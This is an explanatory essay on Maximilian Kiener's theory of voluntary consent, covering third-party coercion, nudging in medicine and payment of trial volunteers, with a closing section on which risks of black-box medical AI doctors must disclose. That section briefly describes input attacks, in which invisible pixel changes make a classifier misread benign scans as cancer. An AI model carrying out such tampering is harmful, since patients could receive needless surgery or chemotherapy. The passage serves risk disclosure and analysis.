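# Maximilian Kiener on voluntary consent, medical AI and personal data

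## What makes consent voluntary, and the case of the coerced tattoo

Maximilian Kiener is a moral and legal philosopher who heads the Institute for Ethics in Technology at Hamburg University of Technology. In his book *Voluntary Consent* (2023), he sets out a theory of when consent is voluntary and applies it to nudging, payment in clinical trials and living organ donation. He has also written on which risks of medical AI doctors must disclose to patients.

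Consent matters because it changes what other people may do. If you let a friend borrow your car, you release her from a duty not to take it, so she doesn't wrong you by driving off in it. Taking it might still be bad. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a guest who borrows her host's car for a trip that isn't very important when the host's family badly needs it. Consent releases people from duties only when it is valid. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* lists the three usual conditions for validity as competence (being able to decide), understanding (knowing what one is agreeing to) and voluntariness. Kiener (2020), in *Consent and Living Organ Donation*, follows the philosopher Alan Wertheimer in treating false beliefs as a problem of information, and pressure and control as problems of voluntariness.

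Kiener's theory concerns voluntariness alone. He calls it Interpersonal Consenter-Consentee Justification (ICCJ), where "consentee" is his word for the person who receives consent. In *Voluntary Consent* he holds that consent is voluntary if and only if the process of obtaining it meets certain principles of justification between the two people. This rules out illegitimate control by the recipient, which is roughly pressure that violates a claim of the consenter and denies her a fair opportunity to decide freely. The idea comes from contractualism, a family of moral theories on which conduct is right if one can justify it to each person it affects.

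### Willingness and options

ICCJ has two older competitors. One is the psychological view, on which voluntariness is a state of the consenter's mind, such as willingness. Kiener tests this view with the case of Sarah, a fifteen-year-old with cystic fibrosis who needs part of a lung from each of her parents. Her mother Debby is happy to donate. Her father James is terrified and would much rather not, but he agrees because he believes he ought to. Al-Khader and several other writers on transplantation would measure how unwilling such a donor is and exclude him above some threshold, because they think a decision so much at odds with a person's own interests is no longer really his.

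Kiener thinks this gets James backwards. James holds his fear at a distance and acts on a moral judgement, which is about as clear an exercise of autonomy as one could want. The conditions of valid consent exist to protect the consenter's autonomy, so reluctance that leaves autonomy intact cannot make consent involuntary. A defender of the willingness view could answer that James is willing at a deeper level, since he endorses the commitment that overrides his fear. Kiener then imagines a James who has always put his own health first and breaks with the habit of a lifetime on seeing his daughter suffer. No settled commitment stands behind that decision, and it still looks like his own. (Kiener grants that this may not be decisive.)

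The other competitor is a circumstantial view, on which voluntariness depends on the consenter's options, so someone with no acceptable alternative consents involuntarily. But a patient with appendicitis has no acceptable alternative to surgery, and few people conclude that the surgeon lacks valid consent. Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, reports a common view that the pressure of natural misfortune leaves consent valid. A defender of the circumstantial view could respond by counting only bad options for which a human wrongdoer is responsible. The revised view must then address the hard case, where there is a wrongdoer but someone else receives the consent.

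### Tattoo

Joseph Millum, a bioethicist then at the US National Institutes of Health, devised the case. Coercer threatens to beat up Victim unless she gets a tattoo from a particular parlour. The tattooist has no special interest in tattooing her and no other way of preventing the beating. Victim would not otherwise want a tattoo, but the beating would clearly be worse. She explains all this to the tattooist and tells him she would rather he went ahead than did anything else. Millum and Kiener both think it is permissible for him to tattoo her.

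In *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, Kiener (2021) points out that this verdict creates a conflict between two ordinary beliefs. The first, the Coercion Principle, is that coercion invalidates consent, whoever does the coercing. By coercion he means severe, illegitimate threats that make a person comply with a demand. The second, the Permissibility Principle, is that certain acts, such as tattooing, are permissible only with valid consent.

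"Permissible" needs pinning down first. An act is narrowly permissible when it does not wrong a particular person, and widely permissible when it is justified in light of everything that matters morally. A surgeon who transplants a kidney with the patient's valid consent does not wrong that patient, yet the operation may be wrong overall if the patient bribed the surgeon to manipulate the waiting list. Conversely, twisting someone's arm may wrong him even when it is the only way to save many lives. Consent creates permission of the narrow kind, so that is the kind at issue here. Two short arguments then collide:

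1. Coercion invalidates consent. Victim consents under coercion. So her consent is invalid.
2. Tattooing someone without wronging her requires her valid consent. The tattooist does not wrong Victim. So her consent is valid.

The second argument would fail if the tattooist did wrong Victim and was merely choosing the lesser evil. Kiener has two reasons for thinking that the tattooist did not wrong her. A person who has been wronged may resent the wrongdoer, demand an apology and perhaps forgive. Victim can respond to Coercer in all these ways, but it would be odd for her to demand an apology from the tattooist, who did what she asked.

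His other reason is a dilemma about what "lesser evil" means. If it means the lesser harm, the tattooist could tattoo her against her will so long as the beating would be worse, and that can't be right. If it means the lesser disrespect, so that tattooing her at her request is less disrespectful than sending her back to Coercer, then the justification depends on her request. But a tattooist who withholds no option from her, overrides nothing and does only what she authorises has met every claim she has on him, and it is hard to see how he still wrongs her.

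Kiener resolves the contradiction by giving up the Coercion Principle. He thinks most writers hold an "Influence-Focus-View", on which the features of the pressure determine whether it invalidates consent, regardless of who exerts it. He proposes a "Recipient-Focus-View" instead. Consent is invalid if it was "obtained by" coercion, which depends on what the recipient did to get it. Consent is valid if it was "merely motivated by" coercion, meaning that the consenter's reason was to escape a threat, but the threat came from a third party and the recipient neither contributed to it nor wronged her in getting her consent. Victim's consent to the tattoo was merely motivated by coercion, so on this view it is valid.

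On Kiener's account, the recipient's misconduct in getting the consent makes it invalid, and its invalidity then makes acting on it wrong. This may sound circular, as if the consent were invalid because acting on it is wrong, but the misconduct that invalidates the consent is an earlier wrong.

### Three ways to obtain consent by coercion

The plainest way is to exert the coercion. The tattooist threatens Victim himself, or works with Coercer.

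The tattooist can also exploit someone else's coercion. In a variant called Tattoo Money, he knows that Victim would do anything to escape and charges her five times his usual price. Coercer never demanded that she pay extra, and her escape doesn't depend on it. Her consent to the price is therefore invalid, but her consent to the tattoo is still valid because she would have given it anyway. The tattooist exploits the coercion only if he uses the threat to extract something further that he has no right to ask for, so making a profit is not enough.

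Finally, the tattooist can help the coercion succeed. In Kiener's example, Mischievous, Coercer is the tattooist's biggest fan and would drop the threat after one phone call from him. Victim asks for help, the tattooist refuses, she consents, and he tattoos her. He has denied her an alternative that would have spared her both the beating and the tattoo without unreasonably burdening him or anyone else. Normally only the coercer decides whether the victim has to suffer anything at all, but here the tattooist does too, and Kiener thinks this invalidates her consent.

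Kiener leaves open how great a sacrifice must be to count as unreasonable, noting that philosophers' answers range from very demanding sacrifices to none at all. This is a large gap, since many real cases will depend on the answer.

Kiener finds the same structure in living organ donation. In his example, Debby threatens that unless James donates an organ, he will face divorce and dismissal from the family company, which would leave him homeless. The hospital's policy is to certify a reluctant donor as "incompatible" without telling the family why. In one version, the surgeon breaks this policy by refusing James the certificate. In another, the surgeon talks to the family, fails to change their minds, and operates only after James insists that donating is best for him in the circumstances. Debby's pressure is the same in both, but Kiener judges the consent involuntary in the first version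 and voluntary in the second. On his account, control counts directly against voluntariness only if it is "transactional", meaning that it arises within the dealings between the person consenting and the person receiving consent. Pressure from outside those dealings, which he calls "global" control, affects what the recipient must do in response.

The Tattoo case is a clearer test of this claim because it involves the threat of a beating, which nobody has a right to make. Debby, by contrast, may well be within her rights to leave James, and Millum already accepts that consent given under a legitimate threat is valid, however strong the pressure.

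### The rival accounts

Millum keeps the Coercion Principle, so he holds that Victim's consent is invalid. But he argues that a recipient may act on invalid consent if doing so is a "reasonable joint decision", in which each side takes the other's viewpoint as seriously as its own. His case Bike sale shows the appeal of this view. Coercer will beat Victim unless she sells her bike for $100. The buyer needs a bike to get to work and cannot afford to give $100 away. Victim would prefer a gift of the money to a sale, and a sale to the beating. The buyer would prefer a sale to no deal, and no deal to giving the money away. She cannot reasonably accept the beating and he cannot reasonably accept the gift, so they should settle on the sale.

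Kiener objects that the recipient's interests have no place here. Suppose someone will kill the tattooist if he tattoos Victim, and Victim manipulates him into doing it anyway. This is clearly not a reasonable joint decision, yet the tattooist does not wrong Victim. The objection is less damaging than it looks, because Kiener has to assume, for the sake of argument, that Millum is talking about narrow permissibility, when Millum was asking more broadly what a recipient may or should do. Kiener's other objection is stronger. A joint decision of this kind involves Victim's request, leaves her free of control by the tattooist and releases him from his duty not to touch her. If it does everything valid consent does, there is no clear reason to call it something else.

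Millum replies with a hard case. Coercer forces Victim to hand $500 to an innocent man, who puts it in his mattress. Victim later escapes and asks for it back. Clearly the man should return it, and the obvious explanation is that she never validly gave it to him. On Kiener's account, though, he did nothing wrong in receiving the money, so the consent looks valid. Kiener could borrow an answer from Enoch's *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024), which compares the man to someone who finds a stash of cash and then learns whose it is. He has to give it back, but not necessarily because the original consent was invalid.

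The remaining rivals agree with Kiener that the recipient's conduct matters, but disagree about which conduct. David Owens, writing mainly about promises, held that a wrong done to the promisor cannot invalidate a promise unless the promisee was involved in it. A promisee who neither made the threat nor knew of it beforehand was not involved. This protects innocent people who rely on what others tell them, and Owens extended it to consent. Kiener answers with a case called Neglect. A woman agrees to give her cousin a kidney only because her uncle is severely coercing her. The surgeon should have noticed the coercion, but he never sees her without the uncle in the room, so she cannot ask for the confidential statement of incompatibility that would have freed her. Because the surgeon neither made the threat nor knew of it, her consent is valid on Owens's test.

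That seems wrong, and on Kiener's account it is wrong because the surgeon facilitated the uncle's success. Kiener admits it is slightly unusual to say someone "obtained" consent by coercion he knew nothing about. Much of the case's force also comes from doctors' special duties to patients. It would be much easier to excuse a tattooist who failed to question a nervous customer.

Tom Dougherty holds that a victim's consent is valid if she sincerely authorises the recipient to act as an extension of her agency, in circumstances beyond the recipient's control. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, describe the kind of example that makes this view attractive. A bully will smash the victim's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, so she asks the bystander to smash it. If the bystander does so, he acts as her proxy and has no better way to treat her.

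In Kiener's counterexample, No Hero, the tattooist has two ways of saving Victim. One involves a smaller, less painful tattoo but would cause the tattooist severe physical harm. The other requires no sacrifice from him, and it is the only one he offers. Victim would choose the first if she controlled his behaviour, so he is not an extension of her agency. She accepts the second, and her consent seems valid because nobody owes her that much sacrifice. Kiener reads Dougherty's proposal as making authorisation sufficient for valid consent but not necessary, so No Hero shows only that the account is incomplete. Bajaj and Tomlin read it as also making authorisation necessary in cases of third-party coercion, and on that reading No Hero refutes it.

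Mollie Gerver's view is the closest to Kiener's. She holds that consent is valid if the recipient gives the victim every option he has a duty to offer, and no autonomy-reducing option he has a duty not to offer. She adds that if the consent is invalid and the recipient knows of the coercion, he is making an implied threat of his own. This fits Tattoo Money very well, because the tattooist is in effect telling Victim to pay or face the beating.

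Kiener argues against Gerver with a case called Envelope. Recipient opens a letter containing a username and password for online banking and an invitation to log on. The letter comes with a video of Victim writing it at gunpoint. Recipient knows that Victim has since escaped, but doesn't know who she is and can't reach her. Victim's consent is surely invalid, but Recipient has threatened nobody and had no chance to offer her anything. Gerver's account either doesn't apply here or gives the wrong answer.

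### What Envelope costs Kiener

Envelope is also a difficult case for Kiener. He needs the recipient to do something wrong that invalidates the consent, but Recipient has done nothing wrong before logging on. Kiener answers that leaving the account alone is itself a free alternative that Recipient can give Victim. By logging on, Recipient denies her that alternative and so helps Coercer succeed. The same act therefore invalidates the consent and wrongly relies on it. Kiener compares this to King Midas's food, which turns to gold and becomes inedible at the same instant, even though it is inedible because it is gold.

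The drawback of Kiener's account is that Victim's consent, written at gunpoint, is valid or indeterminate until Recipient logs on. Kiener calls this implication "unconventional". I would expect consent to determine beforehand whether Recipient may log on, and this consent cannot.

Bajaj and Tomlin raise a similar objection to Gerver, and it applies here too. Suppose Nina tells Matt that he may borrow her car on Tuesday so long as he does not borrow it on Tuesday. Matt has not really been given permission, and neither has Recipient.

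Kiener offers a second solution to readers who dislike the first. On this view, Victim's consent is invalid from the start, but a recipient can "re-validate" it by acting on it without facilitating the coercion, for instance if logging on were the only way to save her life. This describes Envelope more naturally. But it also implies that coercion by itself invalidates consent, whoever exerts it, when the two people never interact. Kiener prefers the first solution because this is much of what he set out to deny.

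### The strongest objection

Enoch thinks that Kiener gets the cases right, and better than Owens, Dougherty or Gerver, but doesn't explain how a threat can ruin Victim's consent towards the man who made it and leave it intact towards somebody else. Enoch's answer is that people always consent to one thing *rather than another*. A man who hires a bodyguard because of a thug's threats consents to paying rather than going unprotected, but not to paying rather than living free of threats. Which contrast matters depends on what the man is entitled to from the person he is dealing with, and he is not entitled to have the bodyguard make the thug disappear.

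Enoch is replying to Kiener's article, and the book partly fills the gap. If voluntariness depends on what the recipient can justify to the consenter, we should expect it to vary with the recipient.

Bajaj and Tomlin raise a more serious objection to Kiener's view, although they do not name him. They take a case in which X will kill Y unless she has sex with Z. Z overhears the threat, Y agrees, and they have sex. Bajaj and Tomlin accept that Z acts permissibly, and that without Y's agreement he would not have. But they argue that calling the sex fully consensual would be mistaken and insulting. On their account, Y's consent is only partially valid. It weakens Z's duty not to have sex with her but does not remove it, and the need to save her life outweighs what remains of the duty. Z therefore wrongs Y even though he does the right thing, and remorse would be appropriate.

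If that is correct, the tattooist does wrong Victim a little. The second argument about Tattoo then fails at its key premise, and Kiener's contradiction never arises. His test of resentment and apology supports his view of the tattoo, where an apology seems out of place, but supports his view of the sex much less. Bajaj and Tomlin's view also has a drawback, since Y cannot release Z completely even if she wants to.

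Kiener's best reply is probably that Y's consent is valid towards Z but invalid towards X, so that X has forced her into sex without valid consent even though Z has not wronged her. But this difference in validity is what Enoch wants explained. The strength of the reply therefore depends on ICCJ's account of what a recipient must be able to justify, and to whom.

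## Manipulation and deception: two people steered towards consent

To work out what a recipient must be able to justify, Kiener looks at influences much gentler than a threat. Patients are less likely to agree to an operation if the doctor says it has a 10% chance of failure than if she says it has a 90% chance of success. The two statements are equivalent, but people weigh losses more heavily than gains. A doctor who knows this can steer a patient without lying to him or threatening him. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein called such influences "nudges". Kiener uses the word broadly, for any influence that works through biases and mental shortcuts and is neither rational persuasion nor coercion.

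Most of the debate about nudges concerns governments, and participants largely agree on three conditions for a permissible nudge. It should be easy to resist, without unusual willpower or special psychological skill. It should be transparent, which for the philosopher Luc Bovens means that a watchful person could detect it. And it should be compatible with rationality, which most writers judge by how a person decides and not by the outcome, so picking the right treatment by tossing a coin would not count as rational.

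In *When Do Nudges Undermine Voluntary Consent?*, Kiener (2021) asks whether these tests also determine when a nudged patient's consent is valid. He assumes that the people in his examples are competent and know the relevant medical details, so any defect in their consent must concern voluntariness. He then describes one case in which none of the three tests is met but the consent seems valid, and another in which all three are met but the consent seems invalid.

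### Betty and the nurse

The first case, Racial Bias, begins with a real patient. Betty has early-stage cervical cancer, and surgery would almost certainly cure her. She refuses it because she believes people with cancer feel ill and lose weight, and she feels very well. Her doctor is black, and her prejudice stops her from trusting the diagnosis.

Kiener then adds a fictional second prejudice. Betty thinks that white men from her religious community are almost infallible. Her doctor knows this and sends in a nurse who is one of them. The nurse says only that she should take the medical evidence very seriously and then make her own decision about surgery.

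His visit fails every test. Betty doesn't know that the team chose him for his effect on her. She would believe almost anything he told her, so she can't easily resist. And trusting someone because of his sex, skin colour and religion is a very unreliable way to reach medical conclusions, even if it led to a good one here.

For Kiener, the validity of Betty's consent depends on what happens next. In one version, she thinks the nurse is telling her to have the operation, and she obeys. Kiener concedes that this consent may be invalid. In the other, she looks at the evidence, realises how stubborn she has been and decides for herself. She would never have consented without the nurse, but his influence no longer explains her consent. She consents because surgery will cure her. Kiener judges this consent valid, and it's hard to disagree.

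A critic might say that the nurse nudged Betty into considering the evidence and not into consenting, so the case is beside the point. Kiener replies that nudges towards evidence can invalidate consent too, for example when a doctor makes some evidence vivid and keeps the rest in the background. That is right, but the case is still unusually favourable to nudging, because the nurse removes an obstacle to valid consent, which few nudges do. Before the nurse arrives, Betty doesn't believe she is ill, so she doesn't understand what she is refusing.

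Even if Betty's consent is valid, the team's use of her prejudice could still be regrettable. Enoch holds in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* that even the best nudges are in tension with autonomy, though he adds that this tension doesn't by itself show which nudges are wrong.

### Alan and the investigator

In the second case, TV Bully, Alan is known for publicly claiming that people have a duty to volunteer for medical research. He has never volunteered himself, because he hates medical procedures. Carl, a clinical investigator, thinks this is hypocritical and holds a grudge against him. Carl secretly arranges for them both to appear on the same live television show, where he asks Alan in front of the audience to join his trial, and Alan says yes.

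Carl relies on several quirks of psychology. People overestimate how much attention others pay to them, underestimate how differently they would decide in a calmer state, and lean towards whatever feels pleasant at the time, such as winning an audience's approval. But Carl doesn't make refusal worse for Alan, because Kiener stipulates that the public would have expected a decision from Alan in the coming weeks anyway.

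Alan's case meets all three tests. He knows Carl well and sees at once exactly what Carl is doing. He reflects on whether to go along with it, and his reasoning is reliable enough to count as rational. He is an experienced interviewee who could dodge the question fairly easily, but he is tired after a long day and doesn't want to displease Carl again.

Kiener thinks that Carl still wrongs Alan, for three reasons. First, Carl makes Alan's decision worse by exposing him to pressures that serve only Carl's purposes and by cutting short his deliberation. Second, Carl sets a trap for Alan. Third, Carl breaks an investigator's duty not to sabotage the decisions of prospective volunteers, which is especially strong because the procedures in a trial may do them no medical good.

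To argue that a wrong can invalidate consent, Kiener appeals to Owens's view that a recipient who wrongs the consenter invalidates her consent. He also appeals to Samuel Pufendorf, who held in the seventeenth century that a recipient can disqualify himself by violating a norm essential to the role in which he receives the consent. Carl both wrongs the consenter and violates such a norm. Kiener admits that the same methods might leave consent voluntary in some settings outside medicine, and that both of his cases are far from ordinary. He doesn't treat them as decisive.

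### Pressure and control

Kiener keeps all three tests but gives each a different role. He uses transparency to check whether an influence is justifiable. The team didn't tell Betty about its plan, but it could tell her afterwards and defend the plan by her own values. In Carl's case, openness rules out deceit but does nothing else to excuse him.

Kiener moves from the patient's actual awareness of the nudge to the doctor's hypothetical disclosure of it, which is a much weaker kind of transparency. De Marco and Douglas (2023), in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, distinguish cases in which the nudged person is aware of the nudge, or easily could be, from cases in which the nudger discloses it, or would be willing to. They report that some critics of government nudging find a merely hypothetical test too weak to prevent abuse. The same worry applies in hospitals,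 where the doctor who wants to use the nudge would also judge whether she could defend it.

The rationality test needs more repair. In its new form, an influence invalidates consent if it

1. controls the decision to consent, as opposed to the person's appreciation of correct and balanced evidence,
2. makes her reasoning considerably less rational than it would otherwise have been, and
3. forces her reasoning to serve other people's ends at the expense of her own.

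Betty's nurse does none of these things, since she would have reasoned from prejudice even without him. Carl does all three. Alan still reasons well enough to pass the original test, but worse than he would have if Carl had left him alone. The second clause depends on a distinction that Kiener thinks many writers neglect, between exploiting existing irrationality and creating more of it.

In a later paper, *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) casts some doubt on that clause. He argues that people can reason well while someone is nudging them, because many mental shortcuts are good rules to reason with. A manipulator can therefore rely on people to reason their way to his ends. If Parmer is right, someone could manipulate Alan without making his reasoning any worse. The revised test would miss this, because an influence must meet all three clauses. To catch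 it, the test would have to rely on the third clause alone.

Kiener changes the role of resistibility most, demoting it to an imperfect proxy for the absence of illegitimate control. ICCJ rules out such control, which includes threatening the consenter with a penalty, taking advantage of her exhaustion, distracting her, or shaming her about her body to get her to agree to cosmetic surgery. Most of these are hard to resist, so difficulty in resisting is a useful warning sign.

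However, the amount of pressure someone is under does not determine whether they are being illegitimately controlled. Suppose someone offers you a million pounds for your sofa when you badly need to pay your mortgage. You would find the offer extremely hard to turn down, but your consent to the sale would be voluntary. Now suppose the buyer instead threatens to beat you unless you sell. Even if you find threats easier to resist than money, your consent is involuntary if you give in.

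Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, compares two cases in which the pressure is equal. In both, a customer tells the owner of a struggling club to let him into the VIP area. In one case he says he will stop coming if refused, and in the other he says he will spread false rumours. Either would cost the club $1,000, but the owner's consent is invalid only in the rumours case. Dougherty concludes that voluntariness can't explain the difference, since the owner acts just as voluntarily in both. Kiener distinguishes the cases in the same way but describes the difference as one of voluntariness, so on his view voluntariness is partly a moral matter and not only a psychological one.

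The proxy appears again in Kiener and Douglas's *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy* (2025). They imagine a student, Alex, whose brain implant gives him a strong urge to rest whenever a seizure threatens. The urge is hard to resist, but it keeps him on a path he has chosen and frees him from frequent seizures. The paper is about autonomy after a patient has consented, so the example supports Kiener's point about resistibility but does not bear directly on voluntary consent.

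### Paying volunteers

The sofa example offers one way to think about payment in clinical trials. In *Paying Research Participants*, Largent and Fernandez Lynch find that laws and guidelines give little guidance on which payments are acceptable, and that people disagree about what "coercion" and "undue inducement" mean in research. On Kiener's account, consent can be voluntary even when a payment is very hard to refuse, as long as offering it does not violate any claim the volunteer has against the investigator.

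But Kiener (2019) argues in *Consent, Threats, and Offers* that an offer can also invalidate consent. In his case Blackmail, an investigator called Roger threatens to report Peter's drug crimes unless Peter enrols in a trial. Roger has the right to report the crimes, but not to use them to recruit Peter. In Last Minute Rescue, the police are already investigating, and Roger offers to destroy crucial evidence if Peter enrols. This is an offer because Peter isn't entitled to the favour and Roger will do nothing if he declines. Kiener thinks Peter's consent is invalid in both cases because Roger abuses his power and has no reasonable grounds for making the demand.

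He also says that informed consent should let people decide on considerations relevant to the medical procedure. That argument would also count against offers of money, which has nothing to do with the procedure either. The abuse of power is a better reason, though it is less obvious in Last Minute Rescue, where Peter might be delighted by the offer. Millum and Garnett, to whom Kiener is replying, hold that an offer can harm someone by subjecting him to another person's will and still leave his consent valid.

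### The three principles

Kiener thinks that his revised tests are correct but complicated, and that a single idea lies behind them. A patient could ask her doctor, "Why is it permissible for you to get my consent in this way?" The doctor needs an adequate answer in terms of the claims that this patient has on him. She need not actually ask, and he need not actually reply. Kiener derives one principle from each test:

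- Trusted Partner: the medical professional must honour the consenter's trust. He must act only in ways that he could disclose to her without causing justified resentment, and he must not abuse a superior position of power over her.
- Equal Moral Standing: he must respect her entitlement to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good (a phrase that Kiener takes from John Rawls).
- Assisted Decision-Making: he must not illegitimately control her decision, but only assist it.

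An influence is justifiable to the consenter if and only if it is consistent with all three principles, and a nudge that violates any of them makes her consent involuntary. Kiener bases the principles on doctors' duties to patients. He says other relationships, such as that between parties to a contract, might need different principles.

Assisting a patient can involve a lot of influence. A doctor may recommend a treatment, make information easier to understand, or push a patient to look at evidence, as Betty's team did. Serious procedures may call for more help than minor ones, and in an emergency the best help may be a plain recommendation. So whether the doctor may say "90% chance of success" seems to depend on whether she says it to inform the patient or to get a yes. Some philosophers are less concerned about framing, and *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* defends the view in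 its title.

A harder case from research practice is the "choice-masking nudge", which McGrew, Raskoff and Berkman (2022) defend in *When Not to Ask*. A research team deliberately obscures a meaningful choice by presenting a default as the standard way forward, although participants can easily opt out. Kiener's principles seem to count against this, since it is difficult to see how hiding a choice helps anyone make it. A defender could reply that most participants would not resent the practice if they learned of it. The nudge would then satisfy Trusted Partner but not Assisted Decision-Making, and it would fail because an influence has to satisfy every principle.

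A case in Kiener and Douglas's chapter shows how demanding assistance might become. Victor, a pianist with bipolar disorder, agrees to a hypothetical implant that steadies his moods but also kills his passion for music. When the implant begins to damage his dexterity, he turns down alternatives that would save his playing, because he no longer cares about it. Although he may be competent, well informed and free from outside interference, Kiener and Douglas think it would be reckless for his doctors simply to accept his continued consent. They would say the same if he stopped taking a drug for his hand tremor. They suggest repeated discussions, or pausing the implant while he decides. They don't call Victor's consent involuntary, but Assisted Decision-Making could require these kinds of help when a treatment has changed what the patient values.

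### A false belief for the patient's good

Kiener's closest example to deception involves a woman who refuses a vaccine because she believes in conspiracy theories. Her doctor asks whether she has considered that anti-vaccine propaganda might be a Russian or Chinese attempt to weaken Americans' health. The woman looks shocked, says nothing for a moment and eventually consents.

In one version, the question makes her see that her way of thinking would support incompatible conclusions, and she gives up conspiracy theories. Kiener thinks the doctor has improved her decision-making and that her consent is valid. In the other, she swaps her old theory for the new one. The doctor encourages this by steering her towards a website that promotes it, or even by pretending to believe it himself. Kiener judges this consent invalid, however good the vaccine is for her. The doctor has steered her without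 strengthening her position in the decision, which violates Equal Moral Standing. The doctor has also encouraged her to rely on a falsehood, which violates Assisted Decision-Making.

Kiener contrasts this with the view of Moti Gorin and three colleagues, who argue that the patient's best interests can justify clinical nudges when open conversation can't overcome the patient's biases. They measure best interests by a professional standard rather than the patient's preferences. Kiener takes their view to imply that the doctor acts permissibly in both versions of the example, though they don't discuss it. He objects that what is best for one patient may not be good for another with different values. He adds that doctors can often nudge people into deciding better, for instance by speaking slowly and calmly or getting them to postpone the decision.

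The comparison is a little unfair to Gorin and his colleagues. A doctor who pretends to believe a conspiracy theory is lying, and someone can approve of nudging patients for their own good without approving of lying to them. Gorin and his colleagues also ask whether the nudge is justified, while Kiener asks whether the consent is valid. Their real disagreement is over a patient whose bias persists after every honest attempt to correct it. Gorin and his colleagues would let the doctor nudge her into treatment, but Kiener would not, so he has to accept that some patients will go without treatment that would help them.

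Kiener elsewhere assigns false beliefs to the information condition, but Bromwich and Millum (2018), in *Lies, Control, and Consent*, help to explain why deception can also be a problem of voluntariness. They distinguish what the recipient must disclose from what the consenter must understand. A surgeon who lies about the risks of an operation controls the patient's decision, and so undermines its voluntariness. By contrast, in an example of innocent mistake that they take from Dougherty, Courtney lets Candace store some antique skis in her basement, and neither of them knows that the skis once belonged to Stalin. Courtney would have refused if she had known, but it is hard to believe that her consent was invalid.

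Deception can therefore defeat voluntariness, information or both. If the doctor lies about the side effects of the vaccine, the woman is misinformed about the procedure and he has also controlled her decision. If he lies only about Russia, she may know everything she needs to know about the vaccine, and only the voluntariness of her consent is defective. *Not What I Agreed To* offers another approach, developed for sexual consent, which focuses on what the deceived person agreed to. That approach works less well here, because the woman agreed to a vaccination and got one.

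### Do the principles explain anything?

Kiener arrived at his principles partly by reflecting on Betty and Alan, so his verdicts on their cases can't give the principles much independent support. His account may also be circular. Assisted Decision-Making forbids illegitimate control, which is pressure that violates a claim the patient has on her doctor, but Kiener says those claims include the claim that the doctor follow the three principles.

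He can avoid the circularity by grounding the patient's claims in duties doctors have anyway, to respect autonomy and promote well-being. Dougherty gives the same kind of answer for threats, since we can explain why it is wrong to control people with threats before we decide whether their consent is valid.

That works well for threats, which almost everyone agrees are wrong, but less well for nudges, because people disagree about whether it is wrong to choose a nurse for his effect on a patient or to hide a choice behind a default. In these cases a doctor can learn from the principles what to think about, but most of the explanation has to come from medical ethics.

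Alan's case is the weakest point in the argument. Carl certainly wrongs him, but not every wrong done in getting consent makes the consent invalid. An investigator who insults a volunteer while recruiting him violates a professional norm, yet the volunteer may still consent freely. By Kiener's own definition, control is illegitimate only if the consenter loses a fair opportunity to decide freely, and it isn't clear that Alan did. He could have said he would think about it. The threat over the sofa leaves you no way to keep the sofa and avoid a beating, however brave you are, whereas Carl attaches no penalty to Alan's refusal. Kiener could reply that Carl took away Alan's time to think, but Alan could have had that time by asking for it.

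Alan also only announces on television that he will take part. Suppose he visits the clinic a week later, reads the forms and calmly signs them. He could still demand an apology for the ambush, but it would be strange for him to complain that Carl had no permission to take his blood. If his consent is valid, meeting the three tests may be enough for voluntary consent, although Betty still shows that it isn't necessary. Kiener would have a more convincing case if Carl had ambushed an ordinary guest with no practice at dodging questions. But such a guest would have found Carl hard to resist, so her consent would also have failed the old test of resistibility.

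## Patients and medical AI: which risks a doctor must disclose

A patient who is completely free to decide may still not give valid consent if he doesn't know enough about what he is agreeing to. Kiener addresses this problem in a paper on medical AI, published online in 2020 and in print in *AI & Society* in 2021. The paper concerns whether consent is informed, not whether it is voluntary, and it does not rely on ICCJ.

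Kiener writes about black-box AI, meaning systems whose individual outputs nobody can explain by inspecting how the system reached them. His example is a Google image-recognition network with 23 million parameters. He argues that doctors must sometimes tell patients about three risks of such systems: an attacker may tamper with the data, an estimate may not fit the patient's circumstances, and the system may be biased. If a doctor doesn't disclose a risk that she ought to, the patient's consent is uninformed. Even when she doesn't need consent, as when she prescribes a drug, she may breach a duty to warn the patient.

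Kiener's test for disclosure uses two standard criteria from medical ethics, the nature of a risk (how bad the outcome would be) and its likelihood. A doctor must disclose a risk when its nature and likelihood pass a threshold, judged from the standpoint of both a reasonable person and the particular patient. For example, a slight paralysis of the hand matters more to a concert pianist than to most people. Kiener relies here on *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, a 2015 UK Supreme Court decision. Following that case, lawyers and philosophers have argued that a doctor must disclose even a very unlikely risk, such as a risk of paralysis well below 1%, if a reasonable person would consider it relevant to the decision.

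Kiener adds that people care about being wronged as well as being harmed. It is worse if someone stamps on your foot deliberately than if they step on it by accident. So he gives extra weight to risks that involve crime or discrimination.

### Tampering with the data

In an "input attack", someone alters the data going into an AI system but not the system itself. By changing pixels in a scan in ways the human eye can't see, an attacker can make the system classify harmless tissue as malignant with over 99% confidence, when it would have classified the original as benign with equal confidence. The patient might then have surgery or chemotherapy for a cancer he doesn't have. The attack leaves no trace in the AI system, so hospital staff can only look for signs of a break-in where they store the scans.

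Several American courts have held that doctors need to disclose only "inherent" risks. In *Jones v Papp* the court defined these as risks that exist in the procedure and are inseparable from it, so doctors need not warn patients about what could happen if someone performs the procedure badly. A critic could argue that doctors need not disclose the risk of sabotage either, since sabotage is a crime and doctors have no special knowledge of criminals. Kiener replies that an input attack can succeed even when the software works normally and the doctor does everything right. He counts the risk as inherent because the vulnerability is inseparable from the AI-based procedure.

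This reply would also require doctors to warn patients about poisoners, since a poisoner could tamper with a hospital drip without any doctor or nurse making a mistake. Doctors don't give that warning. A procedure can be inseparable from a vulnerability to some crime even though the crime is very unlikely. Whether doctors must disclose the risk of an attack on medical AI therefore depends on how likely an attack is, and Kiener offers little evidence of that. He cites attacks on hospitals in several countries and a 600% rise in some traditional cyberattacks early in the COVID-19 pandemic. But he also stresses that input attacks differ from traditional ones, so these figures are weak evidence of how often anyone alters a scan to fool an AI system.

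Kiener has a better argument that doesn't depend on the word "inherent". Suppose a hospital offers two treatments that are the same except that one uses AI, which adds a medical benefit and a risk of input attacks. The doctor must tell the patient about both treatments, and she would mislead him if she mentioned only the benefit. That seems right, and it makes no difference that the risk comes from a criminal. But Kiener assumes in this example that the risk is significant, so the argument can't show that it is.

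### The asthmatic patients

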